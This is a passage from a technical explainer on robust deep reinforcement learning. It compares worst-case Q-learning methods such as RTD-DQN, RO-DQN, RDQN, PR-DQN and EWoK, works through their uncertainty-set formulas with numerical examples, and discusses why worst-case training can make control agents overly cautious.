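Suppose a network has one weight, and Σ, g and n all equal 1. Then K is 0.5, and the update closes half the gap between prediction and target. The uncertainty falls to 0.5, which makes the next K one third. This example leaves out the small amount of uncertainty that the algorithm adds before each step to keep the network learning. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor prove that, if the errors follow bell curves, each update minimises the squared robust error plus a penalty for moving the weights, which is larger for weights with less uncertainty.

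Uncertainty about the dynamics makes the agent more cautious because taking the minimum over the alternative models lowers the target. Uncertainty about the weights doesn't have this effect, since it changes only how far each update moves the network.

In the CartPole test, Deep-RoK was the most robust of the three agents, scoring high over a large range of pole lengths and cart masses. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor credit its treatment of the weights. But its Kalman filter also fits the network differently from Adam, the gradient method that RTD-DQN used, so Deep-RoK may simply have learned more in 700 episodes. Testing a Kalman filter with the standard target would help to settle this, but they left the one they derived out of the comparison.

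Deep-RoK is also hard to scale up. The test network had 562 weights, so Σ had about 316,000 entries. For a network with a million weights, Σ would have a trillion entries.

### RO-DQN: two tasks in one network

Mankowitz and colleagues used the RTD-DQN target in their 2018 experiments to train a network on two tasks at once, CartPole and Acrobot. In Acrobot, a two-link arm hangs from a shoulder joint and has a motor only at the elbow. The agent must swing the arm up to a given height, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step until it succeeds, for up to 500 steps.

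The Robust Options Deep Q Network (RO-DQN) has one option for each of its two tasks. An option is a policy that the agent follows for several steps as a unit. Each option has its own copy of the last hidden layer, and the two options share the rest of the network.

Mankowitz and colleagues sampled five masses between 1 and 5 kilograms for the upper link of Acrobot's arm, in addition to the five pole lengths for CartPole. They drew these samples once, before training, whereas the 2017 test used new samples in every episode. During training, the agents acted for up to 3,000 episodes with the nominal pole length of 0.5 metres or the nominal mass of 1 kilogram. They then played 100 episodes at each test setting, with poles from 0.5 to 5 metres and masses from 1 to 5.5 kilograms.

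The experiment compared three agents:

| Agent | Separate layer for each task | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | Standard | Wavered between the tasks in training and mastered neither |
| Option DQN | Yes | Standard | Learned both tasks, but got worse as the settings changed, especially in CartPole |
| RO-DQN | Yes | Robust | Solved both tasks across the tested settings |

The plain DQN had not learned the tasks properly, so its low scores at other settings are poor evidence of sensitivity. Option DQN is the better baseline because it has the same layers as RO-DQN and differs only in its target. But only RO-DQN's target used the alternative models, so RO-DQN's advantage could again come partly from the variety of models. A simpler agent with coarse linear features also balanced the longer poles without a robust target.

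The nominal pole was the shortest tested, so the experiment covered only changes to longer poles, which rotate more slowly. Except for masses above 5 kilograms, every test setting also fell within the ranges the training models came from. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that their general training scheme converges, but that scheme lets the value estimates settle before each policy change. RO-DQN changes its policy without waiting for them to settle, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

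### What came after

Both tests were early results on small simulated tasks. In 2019, Mankowitz and colleagues applied the same worst-next-state target to nine harder tasks, including simulated bodies that walk, run and hop. Their agents chose forces from a continuous range, which a DQN cannot do directly because it has to compare the values of all available actions. So they added the robust target to MPO, an algorithm that trains a policy network alongside the value network. Each uncertainty set contained three versions of the task, such as three pole lengths. Larger sets gave similar results, so they used three to save computing time.

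The robust agents outperformed the ordinary ones under altered dynamics in all nine tasks, with five training runs per experiment. On two of the tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, Mankowitz and colleagues also tested whether the robust agent did better only because it had more or richer data. Training the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes did not help and sometimes made it worse. Domain randomisation, which trained an ordinary agent in all three versions of the task, gave it the same variety of dynamics, but the robust agent still did much better. The 2017 and 2018 tests lacked this comparison. It is the best evidence here that taking the minimum helps beyond the effect of varied training dynamics, though it comes from two tasks and a different algorithm.

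Other methods do not need a hand-made list of simulators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains an opponent to disturb the agent. This method is practical for tasks with continuous actions but offers no formal guarantee.

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains several neural networks on recorded data to predict the next state and reward. For each state and action, the algorithm uses the network that gives the lowest target. Like RTD-DQN, it takes a minimum, but nobody has to choose pole lengths or build a simulator for each one. Where the data are sparse, the networks' predictions tend to differ, which lowers the target. However, these differences mainly reflect uncertainty about the dynamics that produced the data. If there are plenty of recordings but all come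 from one pole length, the predictions may be nearly identical and give little protection against a different pole.

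## How can the worst case be computed with only one simulator?

RTD-DQN queries several simulators because its uncertainty set is a list of alternative models. The set can instead contain all dynamics within some distance of the nominal model. That set is infinite, so a program can't check its models one at a time. For several kinds of distance, a technique called duality turns the search for the worst-case distribution into a search over one or two numbers, and the resulting formula depends only on the nominal model.

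V(s') is the value of the best action in the next state s'. The robust target is r + γ × W, where W is the lowest average of V(s') under any distribution in the set. The worst distribution can differ between states and actions.

### Four kinds of set

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0. The action's nominal value is 90, ignoring discounting and the immediate reward.

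The simplest set is the contamination set. With probability 1 − R the next state follows the nominal model, and with probability R the worst state follows:

W = (1 − R) × (nominal average of V) + R × (lowest V of any state)

With R = 0.1, this gives 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81, and no search is necessary.

If the set contains all distributions within a total variation distance d of the nominal one, the worst of them takes a probability of d away from the best next states and gives it to the worst state. With d = 0.1, the good state's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so the value is 80. The same answer comes from a search over one number η, which caps the values:

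W = max over η of ( nominal average of min(V, η) − d × (η − lowest V) )

A cap of 50 gives 45 − 5 = 40, while a cap of 100 gives 90 − 10 = 80, the maximum.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures distance by the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, averaged under the new ones. A radius of 0.05 lets the good state's probability fall to about 0.793, for a value of about 79. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, use the dual formula for this set, which for a radius ρ is

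W = max over λ > 0 of ( −λ × log( nominal average of exp(−V/λ) ) − λρ )

In the example, λ = 50 gives 72.8, λ = 117 gives 79.3 and λ = 200 gives 77.4. No λ gives a value above the true worst case, so a search that stops early makes the target too low.

The chi-square distance is the sum of the squared changes in probability, each divided by the corresponding nominal probability. Here, the worst case is the nominal value minus √ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the radius. The standard deviation is 30, so a radius of 0.1 gives a worst case of about 80.5.

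These numbers are close because of how the radii were chosen, not because the sets are interchangeable. KL and chi-square sets can change the probabilities of next states that are possible under the nominal model, but they can't add new ones. In CartPole without noise, each push from a given state leads to just one next state, so a KL set of any radius contains only the nominal model, and training on it gives a standard DQN.

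Contamination has the opposite problem, because it allows a jump to any state. The lowest value in CartPole is 0, for an episode that has ended, so the target becomes r + γ(1 − R) × V(s'). This is the standard target with a smaller discount factor, 0.891 instead of 0.99 if R is 0.1. Total variation gives the same target in CartPole when d equals R. An agent trained on this target plans less far ahead, but the target contains no information about where a longer pole would move.

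### Why one observed next state is not enough

A DQN's replay buffer normally holds one next state for each transition. This is enough for the contamination target if the lowest value is known, because the formula uses the average of V directly and single-sample errors cancel out over many updates. The KL formula takes the logarithm of an average, so these errors don't cancel. If one observed next state replaces the average, the expression reduces to V(s') − λρ. This is largest as λ shrinks to zero, where it equals V(s'), the value in the standard target. In the example, these targets would average 90 instead of 79, and all the robustness would be lost.

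One remedy is to draw several next states for the same state and action. DR-SAC does this without a simulator. Cui and colleagues train a generative network on recorded data to produce plausible next states, which they put into the KL formula. They also train a single function to supply λ for every state and action, instead of running a separate search each time. They report that this cuts training time by over 80% compared with RFQI, an earlier robust method.

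DR-SAC extends soft actor-critic, which trains a policy network for continuous actions, so it is not a DQN. On five control tasks under changed conditions, it earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of ordinary soft actor-critic, though typical gains were smaller. The method depends on the generative network's accuracy, since any error in the next states it generates moves the centre of the uncertainty set.

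Another remedy is to rewrite the formula so that one sample is enough. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, did this for the chi-square set. Its dual formula is

W = max over η of ( η − √(1 + ρ) × √z )

where z is the nominal average of (η − V)², counting only next states worth less than η. One next state gives an estimate of z that is right on average, but the square root of that estimate is not. They therefore replace the root using the identity

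√z = min over u > 0 of ( z/(2u) + u/2 )

For z = 9, u = 3 gives 3 and any other u gives more. Because z is no longer under a root, errors from single samples cancel. The algorithm learns η and u as functions of the state and action. It keeps the value targets frozen for long blocks of updates, much as a DQN's target network does.

Mandal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error after a finite amount of data from one unbroken run, without resets or repeated actions from the same state. The bound holds for every discount factor below 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the data needed for an error of e grow as 1/e⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. The proof assumes finitely many states and approximates values by weighted sums of fixed features, so an error remains if those features cannot represent the true values. It does not cover neural networks, which they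 use in a pendulum experiment, so it does not show that a robust DQN converges.

### A distance that depends on where the next state lies

None of these four distances accounts for how similar two states are, so even a slightly longer pole in CartPole gives the maximum total variation distance. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025; since revised) bases its Robust DQN (RDQN) on a distance that does account for similarity.

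The Sinkhorn distance builds on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Moving all the probability by 0.01 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, however little the old and new next states overlap. The Sinkhorn distance adds a smoothing term that favours spreading the probability over a user-chosen distribution ν. The uncertainty set, or Sinkhorn ball, contains all distributions within a Sinkhorn distance ρ of the nominal one.

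For one observed next state s', the RDQN target is

y = max over λ > 0 of ( −λρ − λτ × log( average over x of exp( −(F(x) + λ × |s' − x|) / (λτ) ) ) )

Here x is a candidate next state drawn from ν, τ sets the strength of the smoothing, and F(x) = r(s, a, x) + γ × V(x) is the value of the transition if it ends in x.

The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of distance. With little smoothing, the logarithm term is approximately the lowest sum of worth and distance penalty, F(x) + λ × |s' − x|, among the candidates x. The formula then subtracts λρ. Suppose s' is worth 95, the worth falls by 50 per unit of distance in one direction, and the state space ends one unit away. The radius ρ is 0.1, so the true worst case is 95 − 5 = 90.

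- At a price of 20, moving is cheap, so the lowest sum is at the far end: 45 + 20 = 65. Subtracting 20 × 0.1 gives 63.
- At a price of 80, moving costs more than it lowers the worth, so the lowest sum is 95 at s' itself. Subtracting 8 gives 87.
- At a price of 50, every position has the same sum of 95. Subtracting 5 gives 90, the maximum.

### One update of RDQN

The agent gathers experience under the nominal model, as in a standard DQN. Each update then works as follows.

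1. The algorithm draws a batch of stored transitions and generates candidate next states for each of them. In the financial experiments, some candidates cover ν as a whole and others lie close to the observed next state. The S&P 500 experiment adds extreme outcomes. Weights correct for the fact that these candidates do not follow ν exactly.
2. It computes the reward and the target network's value for each candidate, along with the candidate's distance from the observed next state.
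3. It removes transitions for which the formula has no finite maximum. This can happen because the smoothing gives even the nominal distribution a positive distance from itself, so the radius must exceed a minimum.
4. It searches for the best λ for each remaining transition with Newton's method, starting from the λ it stored with that transition last time.
5. It uses the resulting maximum as the target and takes a gradient step on the squared error.

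Step 3 can bias the results if the removed transitions are mostly bad outcomes. Lu and colleagues check a large sample beforehand and train only if more than 99.5% of transitions pass.

RDQN needs no alternative simulators and no second attempt from the same state. But step 2 requires the reward for transitions that never happened, whereas a standard DQN uses only the reward it observed. These rewards are easy to compute in trading, where a candidate price change determines the profit, but would be hard to compute for a machine that measures its reward with a sensor.

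Choosing ν also requires some knowledge of the task. In a small test where the worst outcomes were high numbers, a ν that rarely produced high numbers gave the wrong worst case, even with very little smoothing. For CartPole, one would also have to decide how many degrees of lean equal a metre of cart movement when measuring distance.

### The upward bias and the error bounds

The exact formula averages the logarithm over all nominal next states and then chooses one λ for that average. RDQN uses one next state at a time and chooses the best λ for each. Suppose two next states are equally likely. One value of λ gives them scores of 10 and 4, and another gives 6 and 9. The best shared λ gives an average of 7.5, but choosing λ separately gives 10 and 9, which average 9.5. The target is therefore too high, and the agent is less cautious than the uncertainty set requires.

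The exact formula limits the average distance that probability moves, so in the worst case most of the allowed movement can be concentrated on the next states where it does the most harm. RDQN instead applies the same limit to each next state separately. Using more candidates or searching for λ more precisely would not remove the resulting bias.

Lu and colleagues measured the bias in one trained trading agent, using 8,192 simulated next-day returns in each of seven states. They compared it with the robust penalty, the amount by which worst-case reasoning should lower the target. The bias was at most 0.42% of the penalty for a full investment in the index, which was the best action in four of the seven states, and between 2% and 16% for a full bet against the index. This check covers one training run in one task.

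They also prove that applying the robust equation repeatedly and exactly converges for the Sinkhorn ball, as it does for a list of models. If each update is off by at most e in every state, the final values are off by at most e/(1 − γ). The resulting bound on the policy's shortfall is about as loose as the one Mankowitz and colleagues derived for a similar equation.

The larger gap is that e is not guaranteed to be small for a trained network. It has to cover errors from the network's fit, the sampled candidates, the search for λ and unfinished training, as well as the upward bias, which need not shrink with more data. The bounds show how errors would build up if they could be controlled, but they do not prove that RDQN converges.

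### Three experiments with RDQN

In the first experiment, the agent sees a number between 0 and 1 and bets on whether the next one will be higher or lower, or sits out. If it is right, it wins the difference between the two numbers. If it is wrong, it loses the difference multiplied by 1, 5 or 10. Each agent trained on a distribution fitted to only five samples and then played under the true distribution. Lu and colleagues repeated the whole game 100 times with new samples.

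| Loss multiplier | DQN, average reward per step | RDQN, average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| 10 | −0.009 | 0.031 |

Worst-case training helped only when mistakes cost more than correct bets earned. With a multiplier of 5, it mostly improved the bad games. The 5th percentile rose from −0.110 to 0.015, while the median fell from 0.062 to 0.049. Under the fitted distribution, where there was no mismatch, RDQN averaged 0.058 and DQN 0.077.

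The gain also depended on the radius, which is 0.1 in the table. With a multiplier of 5, radii of 0.05 and 0.2 gave averages of 0.031 and 0.027, both slightly below DQN's average.

In the second experiment, agents traded the S&P 500 stock index, choosing among nine positions from a full bet against it to a full investment. They trained on a simulator fitted to past prices and were then tested on real prices from 2021 to 2025. DQN and RDQN used the same code except for the target, and each setting had five training runs.

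In the third experiment, the agent divided money among five US stocks, and the test period ran from July 2021 to June 2026. The portfolio weights vary continuously, so the researchers used the robust target in TD3, an algorithm with a policy network. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the return in excess of cash, divided by the volatility.

| Strategy | Yearly log return, simulator | Yearly log return, market | Sharpe ratio, market |
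|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500: hold the index | 0.101 | 0.123 | 0.585 |
| S&P 500: DQN | 0.231 | 0.079 | 0.367 |
| S&P 500: RDQN, five settings | 0.131 to 0.191 | 0.062 to 0.079 | 0.362 to 0.516 |
| Five stocks: equal weights | 0.096 | 0.146 | 0.796 |
| Five stocks: TD3 | 0.192 | 0.066 | 0.231 |
| Five stocks: robust TD3, two small radii | 0.230 to 0.233 | 0.051 to 0.061 | 0.161 to 0.209 |
| Five stocks: robust TD3, four large radii | 0.098 to 0.113 | 0.113 to 0.124 | 0.558 to 0.638 |

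The ordinary agents did very well in the simulator but lost most of that advantage on real prices. RDQN reduced risk more than it raised returns. Its largest fall from a peak was between 11% and 15%, versus 18% for DQN and 25% for the index. With large radii, the robust agent in the stock experiment earned nearly twice the return of TD3. But holding the index, or equal amounts of the five stocks, earned more than any trained agent and had a better Sharpe ratio.

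Lu and colleagues attribute the shortfall on the index to a market that rose faster than the simulator predicted. The worst-case target made the agents invest less, which was the wrong adjustment for a rising market.

The simulator was also a poor guide for choosing a setting. The RDQN setting with the highest Sharpe ratio in the simulator had the lowest in the market, slightly below DQN's. In the stock experiment, the small radii that performed best in the simulator performed worst on real prices. The large radii were paired with stronger smoothing, so their better results on real prices may not be due to the radius alone. Lu and colleagues found both parameters by trial and error and consider this choice the most important one in the two trading experiments. Someone who can test only in the simulator might well pick a setting that does not help in the market.

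### PR-DQN: a second agent looks for the worst state

*On practical robust reinforcement learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) addresses the unrealistic jumps in the contamination set. In its example, an agent walks across a grid to a goal near a cliff. With ordinary contamination, the agent has the same risk of landing in the cliff on the next step from every square, even those far away. This lowers all targets by about the same amount, so it barely affects which action ranks highest. The paper's adjacent set instead allows only next states that some action can reach from the current state under the nominal model.

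Finding the worst of these neighbours is difficult when there are too many states to list. PR-DQN leaves this to a second network, the pessimistic agent, which trains on the negative of the reward and so learns to do as badly as possible. At each step both agents act from the same state. The main agent reaches s', the pessimistic agent reaches x', and the target for the main network is

y = r + γ × ( (1 − R) × V(s') + R × V(x') )

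The main agent then continues from s', and the pessimistic agent joins it there. If the pessimistic agent followed its own path, it would keep ending episodes early and visit few states.

PR-DQN uses only nominal dynamics, but it needs to take two different actions from the same state. This is possible in a simulator that can save and restore its state, but generally not on a physical robot. The pessimistic agent is also limited to the available actions. In CartPole, it can push the cart the wrong way but cannot lengthen the pole. The adjacent set therefore mainly represents wrong actions, and robustness to new physical parameters would be a side effect. Because the pessimistic agent plans to do badly over many steps, the state it reaches, x', need not be the neighbour that the main network values least.

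In the cliff task, ordinary Q-learning took the shortest path along the edge, while the table version of the method stayed away from the edge. In CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar, Hwang and Hong trained five agents per method and tested each agent 100 times. PR-DQN scored higher than DQN and a contamination-based DQN under most changes to the physical parameters, though DQN sometimes did better when the parameters were unchanged.

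One control experiment suggests that randomness in the nominal model can have a similar effect. On a slippery grid, where the agent moved at random about two thirds of the time during training, ordinary Q-learning did about as well as the robust methods.

### EWoK: training inside the worst case

The methods so far change the target while the agent keeps moving under the nominal model. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, leave the learning algorithm alone and change what happens to the agent. Their method, EWoK, relies on the form of the worst distribution in a KL set:

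worst probability of s' = nominal probability of s' × exp( −(V(s') − ω) / κ )

At each step, EWoK draws N next states from the simulator and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−V(s')/κ), where V is the network's current value estimate. States worth less than the threshold ω become more likely, and states worth more become less likely. A smaller κ makes this shift stronger. The agent then moves to the chosen state, and any standard algorithm, such as DQN, can learn from the result.

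In the example with values 100 and 0, κ = 117 corresponds to the KL radius of 0.05. The bad state should then occur about 21% of the time instead of 10%. But EWoK can only pick from the states it has drawn. With N = 5, 59% of batches contain no bad state, so the bad state occurs only about 17% of the time and the average value is 83 instead of 79. A larger N reduces this error but takes more simulator steps. EWoK also uses the same κ everywhere, whereas a fixed radius would require a different κ for each state and action.

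Moving the agent, rather than changing the target, lets it visit the bad states and correct its predictions there, whereas RTD-DQN depends on predictions for states it may never have reached. However, moving the agent requires the simulator to run the same action from the same state many times, which Wang and colleagues name as a limitation.

The EWoK experiments used Double DQN on CartPole, with random noise added to the state after each step. Without this noise, all N draws would be identical and the method would do nothing. The tests then varied the noise, the cart's mass, the pole's mass and length, and gravity. EWoK scored higher than plain Double DQN away from the training values. It also beat agents trained with domain randomisation, even though those agents had trained on different values of the tested parameter. The changes did not follow the KL set that motivates the method, so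 the benefit extended somewhat beyond what the theory covers.

EWoK also improved robustness in simulated walking tasks, where it was added to algorithms for continuous actions. On the running task, however, the EWoK agent earned less reward than the ordinary agent under the nominal dynamics. Wang and colleagues warn that setting κ too small can make the policy too conservative.

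## Why does worst-case training make an agent too cautious?

Robust agents can lose reward even under the dynamics they trained in, as EWoK did on the running task. This excess caution has four separate causes. The target can combine bad events that never occur together. The uncertainty set can contain dynamics that are too extreme. A little pessimism at each step can add up over a long task. And an agent that avoids certain states may never learn that they are safe.

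### Bad events that cannot occur together

Because of rectangularity, the robust target can assume a different pole length at every step. This can make the target too pessimistic. Suppose an agent has one attempt at each of n doors and earns 1 if it gets through them all. There are n possible models, and in model i, door i jams half the time while the others always open. Under any single model, the agent gets through all the doors with probability 0.5, so its true worst-case value is 0.5.

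The robust equation gives a lower value. With two doors and no discounting, it works backwards from the goal:

- At door 2, the worst model is the one in which door 2 jams. The value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- At door 1, the worst model is the one in which door 1 jams. The value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The value from the robust equation includes both jams, though no model contains both. It is 0.5ⁿ for n doors, which gives 0.25 for two and about 0.001 for ten. If the agent can also stay outside for a safe payoff of 0.3, going through the doors is better under the max-min objective, because it is worth at least 0.5 in every model. An agent that learns from the robust equation stays outside, so it is too cautious even by the worst-case standard.

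Grand-Clément explains that the equation depends only on a larger set of models, called the rectangular extension. This set contains every model that can be built by choosing each state's transitions separately from any model in the original set. With ten doors and ten original models, where each door either jams or opens, the extension contains 1,024 models, including one in which every door jams.

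The harm comes from the models that the extension adds to the set, not from letting the dynamics change over time. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) distinguish a static opponent, which keeps one model for the whole episode, from a dynamic one, which can switch at every step. They cite Iyengar's result that both opponents do equal damage if the set is rectangular and the policy depends only on the current state. For example, a building in which both doors jam half the time throughout the episode is as bad as one in which a fault moves from door to door. The extension adds the first of these buildings to the set.

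Mixing models across states does not lower the worst-case value if one model is the worst in every state. Zouitine and colleagues tested a grid with three corridors, where wind knocks the agent back with probability α, α³ or α⁶. A higher α is worse in all three. Their method, IWOCS, searches for the worst fixed model and reached the same value as the robust equation. In CartPole, the worst pole length probably depends on the push, so mixing could matter more there.

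Under a milder assumption, s-rectangularity, the opponent must use one model for all the actions in a state. In Grand-Clément's three-state example, this restores the benefit of choosing actions by coin toss, but a DQN that always takes its highest-rated action can't do that. The assumption doesn't help with the doors either, because the jams occur in different states.

### Why searching for one worst model is hard

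An obvious remedy is to make the opponent keep one model throughout. With a short list of simulators, a given policy is easy to evaluate this way by running it in each one and taking the lowest score. For larger sets, even this step can be intractable. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that without any assumptions on the set, computing a policy's worst case is NP-hard, even approximately, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that finding the best policy is also hard in general, whether or not the set is convex.

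A proof in Grand-Clément's notes can be restated as a travel problem. One-way roads connect a number of towns. A traveller starts in the capital and receives a reward of 1 on every visit there, so the opponent sets the probability of each road to keep the traveller away for as long as possible. The probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, just as those out of it do. Because of this constraint, the average time between visits to the capital cannot exceed the number of towns. The opponent can push the traveller's total reward down to its theoretical minimum only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Computing the worst case is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a trip exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. Without the constraint, the opponent could set the probabilities of the roads out of each town separately, and a Bellman equation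 would give the worst case.

The best policy may also need memory. In the three-state example with p equal to either 0 or 1, an agent that tosses a coin on every visit to the start earns 2.37. An agent that tosses it once, sees whether it reached the good state and then sticks with the action that works earns 4.29. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, link the two difficulties by tying the existence of a Bellman equation to the agent's inability to learn about its opponent. Keeping the states independent does not always prevent such learning. The set in this example is s-rectangular, yet a single visit to the start reveals p. If p could take any value between 0 and 1, the opponent could choose 0.5. Both actions would then work equally well, and the agent would gain nothing by learning p.

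IWOCS avoids the full problem by solving each model on its list separately, then taking the action whose lowest value across the models is highest. The doors have a value of 0.5 under each model, so the agent goes through. But each value is calculated as if the agent will know the model from the next step on, so the values can be too high. Zouitine and colleagues prove that the values never fall below the rectangular ones, but they don't prove that the values reach the true worst case.

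### Sets that link the states

Other researchers keep a Bellman equation and restrict the opponent. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object that rectangular sets allow every parameter to take its worst value at once. In their coupled sets, at most D states can deviate from the nominal model. If every door always opens in the nominal model and D is 1, only one door can jam, and the value is 0.5 for any number of doors.

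They also show how to choose D. Suppose states deviate independently, and let m be the expected number of deviations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual number is at most

m + (L/3) × (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = log(1/δ)

If each of 100 states has a 2% chance of deviating, m is 2. With 95% confidence, no more than six deviate, whereas a rectangular set allows all 100 to deviate.

If the opponent must choose the deviating states in advance and the agent cannot observe them, the problem is still NP-hard. It becomes tractable if the opponent chooses as the episode unfolds and the agent sees each deviation after it happens. The algorithm then adds the number of remaining deviations, d, to the state and works backwards:

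v(s, d) = max over a of min( nominal value with d left, worst value with d − 1 left )

At door 1 with d = 1, the opponent can jam this door, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or save the deviation for door 2, which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Mannor and colleagues have in mind events that an agent can recognise, such as storms on a helicopter's route or market crashes. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, lists as an advantage that the approach needs no probability distribution over the parameters, though choosing a sensible cap D still requires some idea of how often deviations occur. The cap suits rare shocks better than a lasting change. A longer pole alters the dynamics in every state, so a small D excludes it.

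A more general set, called k-rectangular, can represent such a change. Across everything the agent could have observed so far, at most k different sets of dynamics can remain possible for the states ahead. A rectangular set has k = 1, since observations in one state never narrow down the dynamics in another, and a cap of D deviations gives k = D + 1. A list of five pole lengths would give k = 6 if any single push was enough to identify the length, because the possibilities are the full set of five before the first push and one of five single-length sets afterwards. The agent adds a label for the remaining set to its state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k, and a Bellman equation works again.

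Grand-Clément notes that the agent must observe the transition probabilities themselves, that some sets need a very large k, and that the method covers only fixed-length tasks in which no state recurs. In CartPole without noise, the next state reveals the probabilities, but a standard DQN has no memory to store the label.

Factor-matrix sets, or r-rectangular sets, link states through shared ingredients. Each transition distribution is a mixture

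P(s' | s, a) = u₁(s, a) × w₁(s') + … + uᵣ(s, a) × wᵣ(s')

The weights u are known and fixed, while the opponent chooses each factor w from its own set. For example, one factor could give the probability of each outcome after a breakdown, and many states could use that factor with different weights.

This link is weaker than it looks. Suppose the rewards do not depend on the next state. Then, for any table of values, the version of a factor with the lowest average value is the worst one wherever that factor appears. The same choice of factors is therefore worst in every state, so mixing models across states does not make the worst case any worse. Grand-Clément proves that every policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst-case return over the factor set as over its rectangular extension. If the rewards do depend on the next state, computing the worst case is NP-hard even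 with a single factor.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) concludes more broadly that non-rectangular sets that work with a Bellman equation "do not provide a genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance". A factor set may still produce a less cautious agent than a separate ball of distributions around every state and action, but it would do so because it leaves out some dynamics, and a smaller rectangular set would achieve the same.

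### Sets that are too wide

An agent can also be too cautious when the robust equation finds the true worst case. Suppose it can either take a safe payoff of 0.3 or make 18 risky moves to reach a goal worth 1. If any move fails, the task ends and the agent gets nothing. With a 0.5% risk per move, the agent reaches the goal about 91% of the time. At 20% risk, it succeeds 1.8% of the time, and at 94%, almost never. Crossing is the better choice when the risk per move is below about 6.5%.

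If the set contains the 0.5% and 20% models, the max-min choice is to refuse. Rectangularity does not affect this choice, because the 20% model is the worst at every move. If the risk is really 0.5%, refusing reduces reward by 0.61 on average. Adding more low-risk models would not change the choice, since the minimum depends only on the worst model. An agent that weighted the two models by their probabilities would refuse only if the 20% model had a probability above about 69%.

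Designers still have a reason to include extreme models. Suppose a set built from data contains the true dynamics with 95% probability. Grand-Clément notes that the robust policy then earns at least its worst-case return with at least that probability. A wider set makes this guarantee more reliable but lowers the guaranteed return.

Rectangular sets are another reason to widen the ranges. If each of 100 states has an independently estimated range with a 95% chance of containing the true value, all 100 ranges are right only 0.6% of the time. For a 95% chance that all 100 are right, each range needs a confidence level of about 99.95%, which makes it wider.

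Wang, Si and colleagues describe the trade-off as a choice of how strong to make the opponent. A weak opponent leaves out changes that the agent will meet, while one that is too strong leads to "impractical and overly cautious behavior". In an extreme case, every action has the same terrible worst-case value. The robust target then gives the agent no basis for choosing between actions, even between a sensible precaution and a pointless one.

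### Pessimism over many steps

Whether a set is too wide also depends on the length of the task. With a 20% risk per move and a safe payoff of 0.3, the agent should attempt a five-move crossing, which succeeds 33% of the time, but not a six-move crossing, which succeeds 26% of the time.

The discount factor has a similar effect. The robust target for each state depends on the robust values of later states, so more pessimism accumulates when later states count for more. For an agent that earns 1 per step, a 1% chance per step of permanent failure lowers the value from 100 to about 50 when γ is 0.99, but only from 10 to about 9.2 when γ is 0.9.

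This also disadvantages distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after 18 steps is worth 0.83 now. Under a contamination set with R = 0.1, its robust value is only 0.13, so the agent prefers an immediate, certain reward of 0.3.

This accumulation is realistic if every move really carries a 20% risk, because a long crossing is then hopeless. It is misleading when the target repeats a rare event at every step. Suppose at most two of the 18 moves can have a 20% risk, while the rest keep their 0.5%. The agent then gets across at least 59% of the time and should go. Mannor and colleagues proposed a cap on deviations, which distinguishes these two cases, whereas an ordinary rectangular set does not.

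### States that the agent avoids

Underestimates last longer in training than overestimates because the agent avoids the actions it underrates. Suppose an agent has two actions, prefers to turn back at every point of the 18-move crossing, and picks an action at random 10% of the time. It has a 5% chance of making each move forward and completes the crossing about once in 10²³ attempts, so its replay buffer will contain almost nothing from the far side.

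More visits to the crossing would not always help. If the set is a fixed list of simulators, the 20% model stays on the list whatever the agent experiences, and the crossing keeps its robust value of 0.018. More visits can help if the low value comes partly from the network's errors, or if the algorithm narrows the set as data come in. Zouitine and colleagues cite earlier work that learns and narrows the set this way. But an agent that refuses the crossing would gather no data there to narrow the set.

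Avoidance can be worse when the opponent changes what happens to the agent during training, as in EWoK, and not only the learning target. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) warn that if disturbances are too strong, an agent may never solve the task and so lose the feedback it needs to improve. It may then avoid a route it could have learned to manage.

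### Reward-preserving attacks

Schott and colleagues adjust the opponent's strength to the situation, and give the example of a narrow bridge. If another route is only slightly worse, strong disturbances near the bridge usefully teach the agent to go round. If the bridge is the only way, strong disturbances make the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing from them.

Their opponent must therefore leave part of the reward within reach. For every state and action, an agent that adapts as well as possible to the disturbance must still be able to achieve

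Q ≥ Q_worst + α × (Q_nominal − Q_worst)

Here Q_nominal is the best value without disturbances, and Q_worst is the value against an unrestricted opponent. The parameter α ranges from 0, where the opponent is unrestricted, to 1, where it cannot reduce the achievable value.

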